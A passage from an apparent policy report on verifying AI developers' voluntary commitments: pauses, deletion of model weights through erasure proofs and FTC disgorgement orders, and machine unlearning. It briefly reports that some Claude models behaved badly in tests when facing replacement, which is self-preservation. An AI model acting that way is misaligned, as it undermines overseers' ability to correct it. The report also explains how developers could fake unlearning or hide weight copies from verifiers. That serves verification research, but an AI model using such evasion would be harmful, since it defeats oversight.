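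A novel practice can quickly become common. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published by the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Publishing a framework was common practice by then, almost a year before California required it. A developer can still claim to be first if it describes its act narrowly enough, for instance as the first pause on training models for one specific use.

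A verifier also needs to know when the company decided not to launch. If a board cancelled a launch in March and the company announced in May that it would withhold the model for safety reasons, the announcement changed nothing. Dated minutes would show this, but a company that expects credit for restraint can leave the March decision out of them. It can also keep a launch plan on paper, which costs almost nothing, so that it has something to cancel. A verifier should look for spending and commitments that would make sense only if the company intended to launch, such as reserved chips, signed customer contracts and newly hired support staff.

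Better still, the verifier could collect launch plans at regular intervals, before the developer makes any commitment that could earn credit. California's law already creates some dated records of this kind. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. When they redact a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. A summary could show that a developer was using a model months before announcing that it was withholding the model.

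All this checking costs money. Salzman and Weisbach cite an estimate from about ten years earlier that the overhead of tropical forest projects, including insurance and monitoring, was 30 to 270% of project income. Regulatory approval made up 8 to 50% of that overhead. They take this as a reason to prefer rough proxies, which is reasonable for 7,466 registered carbon projects. A regulator deciding whether to waive a safety test for one of a dozen AI developers has far fewer cases to examine and more to lose from a wrong answer, so requiring proof in each case seems worth the cost.

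### The model OpenAI was not training

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 22, 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is a good case because Altman soon said a good deal about OpenAI's plans. The letter called for a six-month pause that would be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors".

On April 13, Altman said at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly described GPT-5 as already in training. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. He was more precise on May 16, when he testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee, "We don't have plans to do it in the next six months." (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a rush transcript, misattributes this answer to Senator Josh Hawley, who had asked the question.)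 In June he said OpenAI was "nowhere close", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

A six-month pause starting on the day of the letter would have ended on September 22, 2023. If Altman's testimony was accurate, OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 before mid-November. Its later conduct fits this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) reported on November 13 that the company was working on GPT-5 and hoped to raise more money from Microsoft for it. OpenAI did not announce that it was training a successor to GPT-4 until May 2024, as Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. A pledge not to train GPT-5 during those six months would therefore have prevented no training, provided that OpenAI's plans stayed the same.

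That proviso gives the pledge some value. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would change its mind halfway through and start the run. A pledge that it was sure to keep would then have been worth a tenth of the remaining three months, or about nine days, rather than the full six months.

A verifier would also have wanted more than Altman's word. In February 2023 Morgan Stanley had used Nvidia's chip sales figures to claim that GPT-5 training had already begun. The inference was weak, because sales figures can show who bought chips but not what the chips were doing. OpenAI's training schedule and the usage records of its data centers would have shown whether training had begun. They might also have shown whether OpenAI had enough chips for such a run. At the Senate hearing Altman said "we're so short on GPUs", the chips that train and run models, but he was explaining why the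 company did not try to maximize use of its products.

The scope of the pledge might have mattered more than its length. Altman also said in April that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* that it was not asking companies to withdraw existing products. But if an improved GPT-4 counted as a system more powerful than GPT-4, the pause would have restricted work OpenAI was doing that spring, and a pledge would have been additional after all.

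Google was preparing its Gemini model for later that year. The same six-month pledge would probably have delayed Google's work by months and OpenAI's hardly at all. Voluntary pauses are thus prone to the adverse selection that led California's offset program to enroll many forests nobody was logging, because developers with no model to train can sign first.

### Where the capability comes from instead

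Even when a commitment changes a developer's conduct, leakage can leave users with as much access as before. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, for example, but a replica cut the effective delay to six months at most.

Several developers now publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best trail the leading closed models by some months. If open models lag by six months on a capability, a two-year promise to withhold it keeps it from the public for six months at most. A verifier should estimate the lag for the capability in question, since an average across general tests may not apply to, say, finding flaws in software. The lag may also change during a long pause if the trailing developers depend on the leader's ideas.

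Rivals can also copy a model through its answers. A rival sends the model thousands of questions, keeps the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023 a Stanford team used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to give a small Meta model a similar ability to follow instructions, for less than $600. A rival can't do this if nobody outside the developer can use the model, but a restricted release, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, may still give rivals a way to get answers. The verifier should ask who can still question the model and whether the developer would notice somebody collecting answers in bulk.

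In each of these cases another supplier fills the gap by its own efforts, but the developer that holds back can also give another supplier the means to fill it. Akey, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Do carbon markets undermine private climate initiatives?*, found evidence of this in the European Union's carbon market, whose tradable permits are called allowances. Using data from 2008 to 2020, they compared plants in the market owned by 100 companies that had pledged to cut emissions with plants owned by similar companies that had not.

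After a pledge, emissions fell by 21,000 to 35,000 tons a year per plant, or 9 to 15% of the average, and the plants' use of allowances fell by almost exactly as much. But the plants' net sales of allowances rose by 79,000 to 89,000 tons a year, which gave other companies the right to emit what the pledging companies had not. The pledging companies could have lowered total emissions by cancelling their spare allowances instead, but Akey and colleagues found no sign that pledges led to more cancellations. In a later version of the paper, they added that the companies did not cut emissions outside the EU or invest in green technologies either. The companies did get better environmental ratings.

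The sales figure is about three times the fall in emissions, but both estimates are so imprecise that the true amounts may be equal. Akey and colleagues observed the sales but inferred the buyers' extra emissions from the fixed cap. Since 2019, regulators have also been able to hold back allowances from auction when too many are in circulation, which could weaken the effect. Akey and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that the pledges caused the cuts. A company may have planned cleaner equipment for its own reasons and then pledged a reduction it knew was coming. The pledge would then be non-additional for two reasons, because the cut would have happened anyway and somebody else would have used the allowances it freed up.

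In AI, the closest equivalent of a spare emissions allowance is a chip. No law caps total AI training, so displacement needn't be one for one, as it is under an emissions cap. But when chips are scarce, a cloud company that gets capacity back from a pausing developer will soon rent it to another. The equivalent of cancelling allowances would be for the developer to keep the chips and either leave them idle or use them for something a verifier can recognize as harmless. The verifier should therefore ask for the developer's cloud contracts from before and during the pause, along with any agreement to sublet capacity.

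### Commitments that work through other people

All of these tests look for a change in what the developer does now. Wildeford gives several reasons to think that a voluntary commitment can matter even if the developer's behavior stays the same. If enough companies adopt a practice, it becomes the industry standard, which courts consult when deciding whether a company was negligent. Legislators can then write the practice into law with some confidence that it works. Airlines adopted safety standards voluntarily before American regulators required such standards. On this view, Anthropic's first policy could have been valuable even if it only described what the company already did.

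SB 53 gives the argument some support. The framework that California now requires must explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a practice that spreads voluntarily can gain legal weight. The voluntary frameworks came before the law, but that doesn't prove they led to it. Better evidence would be early drafts or committee papers in which legislators relied on the companies' frameworks, or provisions that legislators dropped because no company had tried them.

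A commitment might also bind its maker later, when holding back has become harder. Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, and Wildeford reports that it cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The promise may have stopped some projects before then, but Google dropped it under the kind of pressure it was meant to withstand. To credit a commitment with binding force, a verifier would need evidence of an occasion when the developer wanted to go ahead and could have done so, and internal papers showing that it held back because of the commitment. Before such an occasion arises, a large penalty for withdrawal would be some evidence that the commitment will bind.

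Whether a commitment makes it easier for others to join depends on what is stopping them. Wildeford describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting corners whatever the others do. If that is correct, one company's pledge gives its rivals no reason to follow, and only outside enforcement would help. But some companies may prefer to hold back as long as the others do too, and lack only the assurance that they will. A pledge could provide it even if the company making the pledge gave up nothing. In 2023, a promise from OpenAI not to train GPT-5 might have had more effect on Google than on OpenAI.

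Speakers at the Senate hearing described a situation closer to the prisoner's dilemma. "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race," said Senator Cory Booker. Gary Marcus, a scientist who had signed the open letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to call attention to the problems. That is a legitimate reason to sign, but a signature meant to draw public attention gives competitors no assurance.

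Convincing evidence would start with a rival that had scheduled a training run and had said in writing that it would stop if others did. The verifier would then check whether the rival changed its schedule after the pledge. Similar policies published at about the same time are much weaker evidence. The frameworks Wildeford lists came out around a summit, after governments had already secured joint safety commitments from the industry at an earlier summit in Seoul, so the companies may have been responding to the governments rather than to each other. Good publicity is weaker still, given how well the pledging companies in Europe's carbon market were rated. If a rival does stop, the two developers can't both claim full credit for its pause.

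## Verifying that model weights were deleted

A developer may sincerely promise to delete a model and still leave a copy behind. Verifying a deletion takes four steps. The developer lists every copy of the weights, destroys the copies or the keys that decrypt them, and proves to the verifier that it has done so. The verifier then watches for any copy the list missed. Engineers have recently made good progress on proving destruction. Listing every copy is harder, as Cambridge Analytica's repeated attempts to delete Facebook data showed.

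### Listing and destroying the copies

Even an honest developer may not know how many copies of a model it has. During training, it saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a crash. The finished weights are stored in routine backups and on the servers that run the model for customers, often in several cloud regions. Partners may run copies on their own machines. Engineers also make modified versions, such as ones fine-tuned for particular jobs or compressed for cheaper chips, and a single remaining version can have most of the original's capabilities.

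The list should give each copy's location, the people who control it, and a hash, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file does. The verifier can use the hash to recognize an exact copy that turns up later. But a hash doesn't show which model the file contains, so a developer could surrender a worse model under the better one's name. The verifier should therefore load the model before anyone destroys the file and compare its answers with those of the model on sale.

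Storage bills, transfer logs and interviews with engineers can expose omissions. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, could also give a rough estimate of how many copies haven't been found. Suppose two teams search independently. The first finds 40 copies and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first team also found. The second team has found 60% of the first team's copies, so its 30 copies are probably about 60% of a total of 50. Together the teams have found 46, which leaves about four. This works only for forgotten copies, because the estimate won't include a copy that somebody has hidden well enough to escape both teams.

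Destroying an encryption key can be much quicker than overwriting files. If the developer encrypted the weights from the start, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups nobody remembers. But the verifier has to establish that nobody kept a copy of the key, and a typical key is 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper. The method is convincing mainly when special hardware generated the key and never released it. Even then, chips need decrypted weights to run a model, so somebody could have saved an unencrypted copy while it was running. Key destruction therefore suits backups and remote copies best. On machines that ran the model, the developer should also overwrite the memory.

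### How proof of secure erasure works

A proof of secure erasure is a protocol for showing that a device has overwritten its memory. The device fills its memory with new data and then returns whatever samples the verifier asks for. If the new data take up all the space, the device has no room left for the old contents.

In the first protocol of this kind, from 2010, the verifier sent as much random data as the device had memory, according to Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. Sending that much is slow for large machines, so some later protocols send only a short seed, from which the device computes the rest. This creates an opportunity to cheat, because a device could keep its old contents and recompute each sample when the verifier asks for it. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed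 isolation requirements*, prevent this by using values that are slow to recompute and timing every reply. Their protocol goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random seed.
2. The device uses the seed to calculate a long series of values called labels, most of which depend on earlier labels.
3. The device fills its memory with the labels that would take the most work to recalculate, and discards the rest.
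4. The verifier asks for the label at a random location and times the reply, then repeats this many times.
5. The verifier accepts the proof only if every label is correct and every reply arrived within the limit.

The label of location $n$ is

$$L(n) = H\bigl(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\bigr)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the earlier locations on which $n$ depends, and the bars mean joining the pieces end to end. Nobody can calculate a label without first calculating the labels it depends on. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest number of hashes, one after another, that a cheater needs to recover a label it has thrown away, and $q$ the number it can calculate before the time limit. The proof is sound only if

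$$q < \gamma$$

If this holds, a cheater can answer only for the labels it has stored. If it stores 94% of them and uses the remaining 6% of the memory to hide something, it passes each round with probability about 0.94, and all $r$ rounds with probability about $0.94^r$. Bursuc and colleagues calculated that 112 rounds reduce this to one in a thousand. Catching a cheater that hides something in only 1% of the memory, with the same confidence, would take about 690 rounds, or less than a second at one millisecond per round.

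### Trying it on AI hardware

Researchers designed these protocols to clear malicious software from cheap devices such as sensors. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven of the protocols on three microcontrollers and found them feasible, though slow devices took several seconds. The largest microcontroller had 440 kilobytes of memory, and an AI server has millions of times more.

The engineering company Amodo Design tried Bursuc and colleagues' method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips (samdorey, *Memory Wipes*, 2026). The main difficulty was the number of labels the server had to calculate. Filling 130 gibibytes of memory from a single network of labels would have taken some 61 hours, because the server would have had to calculate about 2,000 labels for every one it kept. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces, each with its own network, reduces this waste, but the pieces can't be too small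 because labels in a small network are quicker to recompute.

Amodo assumed a reply time of one millisecond, in which the server's processor could calculate 40,900 hashes. It then chose pieces for which a cheater would need at least 65,536 hashes. Amodo did not run the test on Nvidia's newer GB200 system, but its scaled-up results implied that filling the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in a rack, would take about 43 minutes. This estimate comes from a corrected analysis, because Amodo's first published results had left out part of the requirement to store only labels that are hard to recompute. An error of that kind is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work before a treaty depends on it.

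The safety margin is also thin, since 65,536 is only 1.6 times 40,900. A developer that had secretly installed a chip twice as fast at hashing could recompute labels in time. Raising the requirement eightfold would widen the margin and, by the scaling rule that samdorey gives, add only about 40% to the number of labels. The verifier would still have to know roughly how fast the fastest available chip is.

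Filling the disks is the slowest step. Amodo's one-terabyte drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes per second, so filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might shorten this, but Amodo has not yet tested it. A day's wait would matter to a verifier who wanted to wipe machines every week, though it hardly matters for a single deletion.

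Some memory has to stay unwiped because it holds the program that does the wiping. Amodo expects to keep this below one gibibyte per tray. That is far too little for the weights of a leading model, but 1,000 trays with one gibibyte each could together hold about a terabyte, enough for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The verifier would therefore need to check the unwiped memory separately, for example by supplying the stripped-down operating system and inspecting the memory it occupies.

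### What an erased machine doesn't prove

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only one set of machines at one time. It can't reveal a copy on a drive that somebody removed the day before, in a partner's data center, or on a thief's computer. A developer could also copy the weights just before the test begins without being detected, unless someone is recording what leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using network taps for this.

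The verifier also has to wipe all connected machines together, or the developer could move the weights from one to another to avoid the wipe. The time limit doesn't prevent this, because a signal in optical fiber can travel to a building 100 kilometers away and back in one millisecond. A helper there could in principle store the labels and supply them when asked. Bursuc and colleagues assume that any helper is too far away to answer in time. In a data center, where the next server is a meter away, the verifier would have to enforce that assumption by unplugging cables or wiping the neighboring servers too. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it. A finer timing test, like the one in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), may help to tell whether data are in a chip's own memory or somewhere else.

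Despite its name, the protocol is also not meant to prevent forensic recovery. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish it from tools that make data unrecoverable in a laboratory. The difference matters for solid-state drives because old data may survive in spare cells that the computer can't address directly. If the weights are dangerous enough, the developer should shred the drives afterwards, which costs little compared with the model.

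For these reasons, MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes memory wiping as one of several safeguards, along with cutting machines off from networks, monitoring them physically and accounting for resources. To cheat despite an erasure proof, a developer would have to copy the weights elsewhere beforehand and keep everyone involved quiet. That makes cheating harder, but the proof should give little reassurance to a verifier who hasn't checked the list of copies.

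### What regulators have accepted as proof

Regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models, although these models were small by current standards and the aim was to protect privacy. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used it against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to predict voters' personalities. The table summarizes three FTC orders. Its sources are the *Final Order* in the Cambridge Analytica case, the *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, and *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), which describes the settlement with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo.

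| Company and year | What it had to destroy | Time allowed | Evidence it had to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and any algorithms derived from them | 10 days | Sworn statement; names of everyone who had received the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models developed with biometric data from users' photos and videos | 90 days | Sworn statement; compliance report after one year |
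| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models developed with children's data | 90 days | Sworn statement |

None of these orders required an outsider to test whether the models were gone. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, devoted one sentence of its 2022 compliance report to the deletion, stating that it had submitted the required statements on time. The attached exhibit consists of forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order. For 20 years, however, the FTC can demand records, interview willing employees and have its staff pose as customers, and the company risks civil penalties if it breaks the order.

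A sworn statement gives an executive a strong reason not to lie, but it doesn't help if the executive doesn't know where the copies are. Cambridge Analytica shows how easily that can happen. Facebook got the company to delete the data in January 2016. Engadget's *Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data models survived until 2017* (2018) reports that, according to former employees, models derived from the data stayed in a "hidden corner" of a server until an audit in March 2017. The company denied keeping a secret cache. In April 2017 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed a certificate saying that the Facebook data had been destroyed in "both active and redundant storage".

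Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later seized the company's equipment. The ICO (2020) reported in a letter to Parliament that the company's staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 to find and delete the data. Employees were still deleting material from linked databases, backups and Amazon's cloud more than a year later, around the time Nix signed the certificate. Internal messages showed confusion about whether the deletion had worked. Investigators also found data that appeared to come from the company and its supplier in personal Gmail accounts, and evidence that people at other organizations had received some of it.

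This required the ICO to get a search warrant and review 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers, and 700 terabytes of data. Even then, the ICO couldn't always tell whether what it found came from the original Facebook app, and it asked the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies. It could do more about the material it held, and had models and derivatives destroyed before returning equipment to the company's administrators. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when the FTC issued its order in November 2019, and nobody opposed the order.

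Later cases have paid more attention to copies held by others. In its December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC required the company to delete facial-recognition data and the algorithms built with them, and to tell third parties to do the same. In another case, the third party acted without an order. The dating site OkCupid had given three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Without those answers, an outsider can't judge whether the list of copies is complete or whether the deletion was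 additional, since a company might well have discarded face-recognition models from 2014 anyway.

The FTC may order fewer deletions in future. Mark Meador, one of its commissioners, said in March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He also said that "all options are definitely on the table" (quoted in Law360, *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

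### Training the model again

Deleting a model completely may not remove a capability permanently, because the developer can train another model on different data. Paravision continued to sell face recognition after destroying the Everalbum models. In 2022 it reported that its products had been trained on other images and ranked among the best in the world. The FTC's order worked if the aim was to stop the company from profiting from its users' photos, but it would have failed as a way to deprive the company of face recognition.

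How soon others can replace a deleted model depends largely on how fast the cost of training falls. If the cost halves at regular intervals, then

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost of training an equivalent model on the day of the deletion, $C(t)$ is the cost after a time $t$, and $h$ is the time in which the cost halves. An equivalent model here means one that performs as well. Retraining won't reproduce the same weights, but for most dangerous capabilities that makes no difference.

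GPT-2 provides an unusually long record of such costs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that the computing for the original 2019 training run cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he trained a model of similar quality for $672, and by the end of January 2026 he could do it for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of almost 590 in seven years, or 9.2 halvings, so $h$ was about nine months.

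The decline wasn't steady, though. The cost took about 11 months to halve between 2019 and July 2024, but less than six months over the next year and a half. Part of the difference may be because Karpathy didn't use the same test of quality both times. He was also working with a small model that many enthusiasts had spent years optimizing, which may not be typical.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made a broader estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Cheaper chips would make the cost in dollars fall even faster. Since these data end in 2023 and the recent GPT-2 figures suggest acceleration, nine months now looks like a cautious central value for $h$, and a verifier should also try six months.

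Suppose a developer deletes a model that would cost $100 million to train again, and the verifier worries about groups that can spend $1 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 6.6 halvings. Such groups could afford the model after about five years if $h$ is nine months, or after three years and four months if $h$ is six months. Both figures assume that the groups have the necessary data and skill, which the formula leaves out. But a group that can learn from the answers of a surviving model may need much less money than the formula gives.

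The formula is of little use for the developer that deleted the model, because that developer could afford the training run once, probably still can, and already knows which methods work. The deletion may last only as long as a new training run takes, perhaps a few months. This is why Anthropic's old deletion clause needed the neighboring ban on training an equally capable model. An agreement could also require the developer to destroy the training data, as the FTC's orders did. This would raise $C_0$ if the data were hard to collect again, but only slightly if the data were text that anyone can download from the web.

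### Reasons to keep the weights

Developers sometimes have good reasons not to delete a model's weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It said that some users value particular models, that old models are useful for research, and that models might have interests of their own. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

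Until Anthropic dropped its deletion clause in 2026, the clause could conflict with the company's promise to preserve model weights. If Anthropic couldn't secure a model in heavy internal use, the clause would have called for deleting weights the company had promised to preserve. A developer that makes both promises should state which takes priority.

Courts can create the same conflict, since a model that has caused harm may be evidence. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that another legal duty required it to preserve, but the company had to describe the material under oath and confirm its destruction within 30 days after that duty ended. A deletion commitment for a large model could use the same rule.

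If preserving the weights takes priority, the developer could encrypt them, delete every unencrypted copy, and divide the key among several independent holders, for example five, any three of whom could restore it. A verifier should treat this as withholding rather than deletion, because the model can be running again within hours if three holders agree. The arrangement also has to remain in force if the company closes. Anthropic's promise applies only while the company exists, and if a developer goes bankrupt, its stored weights may be among the most valuable assets its creditors can sell.

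## Verifying that a model has unlearned

A developer that wants to keep a model can promise that certain training data no longer influence it, or that it no longer has a certain ability. These claims need different evidence, and a developer can easily offer a verifier proof of the wrong one.

### Forgetting data and losing an ability

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to delete their data. Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) report in *Proof of Unlearning* that regulators in Britain and the United States expect a company to honor such a request by retraining the model without the data or by deleting the model. The FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW likewise identified the models to destroy by the data used to develop them.

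Safety commitments, such as a promise that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, are usually about what the model can do, wherever it learned to do it. Under California's SB 53, developers describe how they reduce catastrophic risks, so a developer that mentioned unlearning in its safety framework would presumably be claiming that a dangerous ability was gone.

A claim that a model is free of the influence of certain training data can be true while a claim that it has lost a capability is false, and vice versa. Paravision stopped using the Everalbum photos but could still recognize faces. A developer could also fine-tune a model until it performed very badly at chemistry, while its weights might still reflect every chemistry textbook in the training data.

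*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses cases like Paravision's to criticize the usual definition of unlearning. Models routinely infer or reproduce material they never trained on, so a model retrained without some harmful text may still produce harmful text. The paper proposes that researchers instead seek statistical guarantees about what a deployed model produces, and separately protect training records from anyone who has the weights. This is closer to what the public wants from many safety commitments. But a developer can also control output with a filter that leaves the weights unchanged. A verifier should treat such a filter as withholding the capability, because the capability returns when somebody removes the filter.

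The two claims also differ in whether anyone can list the data to be unlearned. Most methods for checking unlearning start from such a list. A person can say which photos they want removed, but nobody can list every text that helped a model learn chemistry.

### Retraining the model or editing it

Exact unlearning gives the result that training would have given if the developer had never used the data. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $F$ the part to forget and $U$ the unlearning method. The method is exact if

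$$U\bigl(A(D),\,F\bigr) \sim A(D \setminus F)$$

where $D \setminus F$ is the data without $F$, and the symbol $\sim$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition, which Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) give in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, compares distributions because training involves random choices. Two honest training runs on the same data will usually end with different weights.

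The obvious way to make a model unlearn data is to retrain it from scratch without that data, which for a leading model could cost about as much as the original training. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data into parts and training a separate small model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Weng and colleagues cite speedups of 2.45 to 4.63 times, which would still leave retraining expensive.

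Some exact methods for simpler models need much less computation. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) built image classifiers in which the data enter only through sums, so deleting a record mostly means subtracting its share. The resulting models matched full retraining for all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. But the version that covered every weight correctly classified only 49% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories.

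Approximate unlearning edits the trained model instead. A developer can record how much each training record changed the weights and later subtract those changes, though some of the record's influence remains because later training steps built on them. A developer can also train the model to make more errors on the unwanted data. Microsoft's attempt to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter was approximate. Some approximate methods have a mathematical bound on how far the result can be from a model retrained without the data, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that most methods for deep networks, the kind behind all leading models, have no guarantee.

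### Testing the model's answers

The least demanding check is an output test, which only requires querying the model. The verifier can measure how often the model answers correctly about the forgotten data, or use a membership inference test to try to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on than about similar records they weren't, so unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training set.

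A model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another. Xue and colleagues cite one such case and warn that developers may publish only the favorable results. A more basic problem is that the developer being audited also controls the answers to the tests.

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested verification on image classifiers, including one that recognized faces. The requests were to forget either a whole class, such as one person's face, or a sample of individual images. Some models had really unlearned, by six different methods, and others only appeared to have done so. Three output tests accepted the models that only appeared to have unlearned in 97.0% of trials for class requests and 97.7% for sample requests.

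Zhou and colleagues also built a check that looks inside the model. The table compares it with the best of the three output tests.

| Check | Genuine unlearning accepted (class / sample) | Fakes accepted (class / sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Best output test | 93.1% / 89.8% | 96.8% / 97.7% |
| Internal check | 98.9% / 94.9% | 0.5% / 0.2% |

The fakes did better on the output test than the honest models. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is faking a sample request. If the model passes the output test, that chance rises to 21%. If it passes the internal check, the chance falls to about one in 1,900. These figures apply only to fakes like the ones in the experiment. Output tests can still catch careless unlearning by a developer that isn't trying to cheat, but they give almost no protection against one that wants to deceive.

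Better output tests can't verify that a model has unlearned something. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for any model that gives the right answers, there is another that gives identical answers to every possible input while its internal layers still hold everything the original model had learned, so no score calculated from answers alone can distinguish the two.

### Markers planted before training

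People who expect to ask for their data to be deleted can mark it before training. For example, they can add a faint pattern to their photos and test whether the trained model reacts to it. If the model reacts before the deletion but not afterwards, this suggests that it has unlearned the photos.

*SMS* (2025) requires that a marker-based check nearly always find a marker that is present and rarely respond to the wrong one, and that the markers not make the model noticeably worse. A good marker gives the verifier a clearer signal than the model's ordinary confidence does. It also shows that the model learned from the data in the first place, which a developer might otherwise deny.

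However, the verifier still reads the marker from the model's answers, so the marker's disappearance is no more proof of unlearning than any other output. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues add in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* that there is no theory of when marker schemes work. Nobody can add markers to data that a developer has already used. A marker also belongs to particular records, so it can disappear while the model keeps the ability it learned from them.

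### Looking inside the model

With more access, a verifier can examine a model's internal representations, the numbers its layers compute before producing an answer. Zhou and colleagues ran the original model and the supposedly unlearned one on images the latter was meant to forget and on images it was meant to remember. For each set, they compared which units were active, how far each image's representation had moved, whether its nearest neighbors had changed, and how well it still fitted among images of its kind. A model passed only if at least two of these four measures had changed more for the forgotten images than for the remembered ones, by more than chance would explain.

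The comparison with retained images matters because almost any further training changes a model's internals. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model to fit the supposedly forgotten images even more closely, the check correctly rejected it in 96.8% of class trials and 92.9% of sample trials.

The check was less strict about incomplete unlearning. In one experiment, models that had unlearned only three quarters of the requested data passed 84% of the time when the request was for classes and 65% of the time when it was for samples. Passing this check isn't enough if one remaining record could do harm.

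The check also assumes that the testing environment runs the submitted model and reports its true internal numbers. Zhou and colleagues leave open how to guarantee this. A developer that runs the environment could falsify the internal numbers as well as the answers, so the verifier needs its own machines or some proof of what the developer's machines ran. The verifier also needs the original model for comparison, so the developer can't destroy it until after the check.

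The accuracy figures are for image classifiers and may not hold for language models, which Zhou and colleagues leave for later work. The underlying problem also affects language models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) analyzes language models that are supposed to have unlearned something, such as hazardous biological knowledge. It shows mathematically that the trace in a model's answers can become very small while the amount of information in its internal layers stays above a fixed minimum, because different parts of the model determine the two.

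A verifier who looks inside a model also has to know how much knowledge to expect there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that some should remain, because a model that never saw a picture of a leopard may still represent leopards as a distinct group after seeing other cats. They retrain several models without the data to be unlearned and measure how much a simple probe can recover from each layer. An unlearned model should score within the range of the retrained ones at every layer. A higher score suggests that the data are still there, and a lower one means that the method erased more than retraining would have.

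These retrained models serve as controls, like unprotected land in a study of forest credits. They are better controls than the land because they differ from the original only in the data and in random chance. They are affordable for small classifiers. For a leading language model, the verifier would have to pay for several full training runs, although the purpose of unlearning is to avoid a full retraining.

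More openness can also harm the people whose data a developer has removed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared a small model before and after an exact deletion, they could pick out the deleted record from a pair 89 to 98% of the time. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) found the same tension in language models. None of the eleven unlearning methods it tested combined good forgetting, good performance on everything else, resistance to membership tests and evidence that a user could verify. It proposes building in a signal that is visible to an auditor with internal access but hidden from anyone who sees only the model's answers, so the result again depends on who gets internal access.

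### The same weights with a different history

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that even a verifier with access to everything, including the weights, can't settle whether a model has unlearned a record.

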